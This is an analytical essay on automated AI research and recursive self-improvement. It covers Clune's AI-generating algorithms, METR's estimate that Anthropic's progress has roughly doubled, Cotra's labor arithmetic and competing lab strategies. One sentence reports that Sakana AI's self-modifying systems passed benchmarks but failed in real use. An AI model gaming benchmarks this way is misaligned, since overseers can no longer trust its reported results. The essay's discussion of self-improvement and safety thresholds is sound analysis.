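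He means the difficulty of exploration, since an agent that starts with random actions may never stumble on a reward. His main example is Video PreTraining (VPT), a 2022 OpenAI project on the game Minecraft. The internet has plenty of videos of people playing, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The VPT team therefore trained one network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is fairly easy because the later frames show what happened next. That network labeled about 70,000 hours of video. A second network, with about 500 million parameters, learned to predict a player's next action from past frames alone. Using RL to train this second network further produced an agent that could make diamond tools, a task that takes a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

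Clune notes that evolution took 3.5 billion years to produce humans, and that pretraining of this kind lets researchers "leapfrog to the interesting part". He also uses foundation models to judge which tasks are interesting, as in OMNI-EPIC, and to write environments as computer code. He now counts code as a second "Darwin Complete" encoding, alongside neural networks.

Two further systems in the slides apply the same approach to research itself. One is Meta Agent Search, in which a language model reads an archive of earlier agents, each a Python program built around a language model, and writes a new one that should be interestingly different. The model revises the program until it is new and free of errors, and the program joins the archive if it is good or interesting. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on several reasoning tasks. The agent that writes the others stays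 fixed, and Clune lists improving it as future work.

The AI Scientist, which Clune developed with Sakana AI and others, covers more of the research process. It proposes an idea in machine learning, searches the literature to check that the idea is new, edits a template of experimental code, runs the experiments, writes a paper, and has a language model review it. The automated reviewer gave most of the early papers scores between 3 and 5, which means rejection or borderline, and scored a few high enough for a weak acceptance. A paper from the second version passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The system is designed to archive its papers and build on them, but the slides still list "building on its own discoveries" under future work. This step matters most for open-endedness, because without it the system writes a series of separate papers.

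Evolution shows that search can produce intelligence from scratch, but not that automated search will make better use of a pretrained model than human researchers will. The head-start claim needs other evidence for that. Using human data also makes the AI-GA depend on hand-designed training, because a hand-designed pipeline has to supply the starting model. If that pipeline reached general AI by itself, the search would be unnecessary.

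Clune has amended his thesis, but he still expects algorithms to design the later stages, replacing hand-designed architectures, learning rules and environments. He also still calls open-endedness the "likely" fastest path to AI in his slides. The amendment removes a serious objection, since the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations doesn't apply to an AI-GA that starts with a language model and so doesn't have to repeat evolution.

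In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. This is hard to defend, because STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions, counts as self-improving but doesn't search for a new architecture, learning rule or environment. If the terms meant the same thing, most companies that train large models with RL would already be building AI-GAs, and the forecast that AI-GAs will win would be almost uninformative.

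### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR. A small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, with the equivalent of two to three full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

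The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

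METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would weaken the finding much more than the second.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". The assessment therefore strongly supports the contribution claim, but gives at most an early hint of the head-start claim.

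Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

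METR took no payment for the work beyond free use of Claude, which it needed mostly for data analysis. It acknowledges that it depends on companies' goodwill for future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is the forecaster behind the evolution anchor and now works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

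Let *a* be the growth rate of effective computation that comes from better algorithms and *c* the growth rate that comes from more training computation. Total growth is *a* + *c*. If *c* stays the same and the total doubles, algorithms have to improve at the rate

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

which is 2 + c/a times the old rate. That makes 3 times if the two sources were equally important before, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI.

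Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settles on roughly ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, although people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

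The result depends heavily on the acceleration figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times and the two sources of growth were equal, the same formula implies that algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast. That would take only about 3.2 times as much labor, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption about quality, since agents can easily produce code that nobody needs. Others at METR disagree with him. His figure is a lower bound for an earlier period, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's.

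If Cotra is even roughly right, research labor at one company would grow about tenfold within a few years, so Patel's suggestion that AI researchers could make detailed hand-crafting worthwhile again would become a practical question.

### An older explanation for the speed-up

The speedup that METR attributes to AI could plausibly have come from reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning instead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the best OpenAI models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Reasoning models, which RL trains to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared at about that time, and coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not roughly double until late 2025. Since each company had one such speedup, Anthropic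 may simply have scaled up its reasoning RL later than OpenAI did.

An analysis by Epoch AI fits this account of the earlier change. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, and reasoning models seemed to be driving the acceleration.

Anthropic also attributes the identifiable gains in one large advance, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research rather than AI assistance. The company, which restricted the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, reached this conclusion after interviewing the model's researchers. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as "confidently" attributing the gains to people. The models available to the researchers while they worked came from an earlier, less capable generation.

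Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who considers only released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) If people produced that jump, the public record would contain little sign of acceleration by AI. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models in METR's data rule out the single-jump reading, because they continue the faster trend after Mythos.

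Better use of the same amount of training computation, such as moving more of it to RL, could also have contributed to the faster trend. METR's confidence about training computation doesn't rule this out. But METR saw internal figures on RL and on the computation used in each area, so it may have had good reasons, which it could not publish, to reject this explanation. The public evidence makes the acceleration likely, but the 80% share for AI is an informed guess that outsiders can't check.

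### Anthropic's declaration

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The statement appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the statement with earlier versions and with the policy.

Under the policy, a company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

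Anthropic based its filing on what it expects, citing future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had published an assessment that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this judgment was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing concerns the company's direction. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models, say how much acceleration it expects from them, or give a date.

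A safety policy can reasonably rely on forecasts, because benchmark scores reveal faster research only after it is finished. For example, Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

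The declaration adds little to METR's findings as evidence about the two routes. It also comes from a company that is selling shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" of self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan. The filing does include admissions that could worry investors, such as that Anthropic has previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

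### Three bets on self-improvement

The organizations pursuing automated AI research disagree about whether it most needs new kinds of search, efficient use of limited computation, or stronger models and more computation.

Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) is betting on new kinds of search. Clune, one of its founders, thinks open-ended algorithms are probably the quickest way to general AI. He also believes that self-improving AI is inevitable and that its benefits, such as cures for all diseases, will probably outweigh its risks. He thinks open-ended methods can also make it safer by automatically looking for a model's surprising abilities and failures before users run into them. He has a commercial interest in these opinions, though he held the main one long before he co-founded the company. Recursive's gains on three benchmarks show that its system works, but they don't yet show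 that its approach is faster than giving a large laboratory's agents the same tasks and budget.

Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement. The laboratory aims to be the most sample-efficient of its kind, learning as much as possible from each trial. The company argues that Japan has less computation than the largest American and Chinese developers and should turn this limit into an advantage. It plans to build models for agents, use them to run its AI Scientist, and have the AI Scientist design better models. An early result was DiscoPOP, a loss function for training models on people's preferences, which a language model wrote in 2024 during an evolutionary search. DiscoPOP is a small example of a learning rule discovered automatically, starting from human data.

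Sakana AI's case for small budgets is weaker than its record of results. It attributes ALE-Agent's win over 804 human participants in a programming contest to "massive inference-time scaling", which means using a lot of computation while solving the problem. Later in the same announcement, it says the win came without "burning more inference". Its appeal to evolution has a similar flaw, because although a human brain runs on very little power, evolution used an enormous amount of computation to find its design. The company also says ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 samples, but Gideoni and colleagues found that simple repeated sampling often matched that system on equal budgets.

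In Cotra's model, if experiments and labor matter equally, a laboratory betting on efficiency with a tenth of its rivals' computation for experiments needs ten times as much effective labor to keep up. Its agents run on the same scarce chips, so the extra labor would have to come from better ideas or much more efficient agents. Sakana AI also has an interest in concluding that national budgets are enough, since it looks to Japan's national AI strategy for support. However, it acknowledges in its announcement that some evolutionary loops drifted away from useful problems and that some self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in real use.

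The largest laboratories hope to make progress by applying their own models to their own research, with far more computation than anyone else has. Perrigo (2026) observes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic pursue self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish regular figures on how much of their research AI does. A straight line through the two figures it has disclosed, zero in February and 26% in August, reaches 100% around January 2028. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who puts near-full automation at the end of 2027. Two points can't establish a trend, though, and the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

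### Four systems compared

None of these efforts is a pure example of either route. They differ in who sets the objective, who designs the search (the procedure that decides what to try next), and whether the system generates new problems.

| System | Who sets the objective | Who designs the search | Does it generate new problems? | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model trained with RL | Developers, through rewards and verifiers | Developers, who choose the learning rule and the order of stages | Often, but mostly of kinds that people chose | None by itself |
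| Autoresearch loop | A person, who fixes the loss and the training time | A person writes the loop, and the agent picks each change | No | Head-start, for parts of the learner |
| Recursive's system | People, who chose the three benchmarks | The company's engineers, with agents choosing and combining lines of research | Not in its published results | Head-start, for parts of the learner and its code |
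| A laboratory's internal agents | Researchers, through high-level prompts | Researchers and agents together | Unknown | Contribution, with early signs of head-start |

People set the top-level objective for every system in the table. This doesn't disqualify a system as an AI-GA, because Clune allowed for a search with a target. But he preferred open-ended search as a route to general AI, and none of the four systems has demonstrated open-ended search. The autoresearch loop comes closest to automated design in the ordinary sense, since an agent may rewrite nearly all of another model's training code. It also has the narrowest goal, which is to lower the loss of one small model.

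Frontier training, by contrast, uses a growing number of generated tasks, while people still choose most of the learner's design. A system combining the two approaches would improve the learner and also invent the problems used to judge it. DiscoRL got better results with more varied environments, which suggests that this could be worthwhile, but the invented problems would need a filter at least as reliable as those self-play already depends on.

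The internal agents are the most important case and the hardest to classify. They have the best evidence of faster progress, but they look the least like a single algorithm, because people and agents share the decisions in ways that no company has described in detail. The share of tasks that Claude leads doesn't show who makes the design choices. Suppose a researcher decides to replace a model's attention mechanism, and agents then lead 99 tasks to build and test the replacement. The agents have led 99 tasks out of 100, but the researcher chose the architecture.
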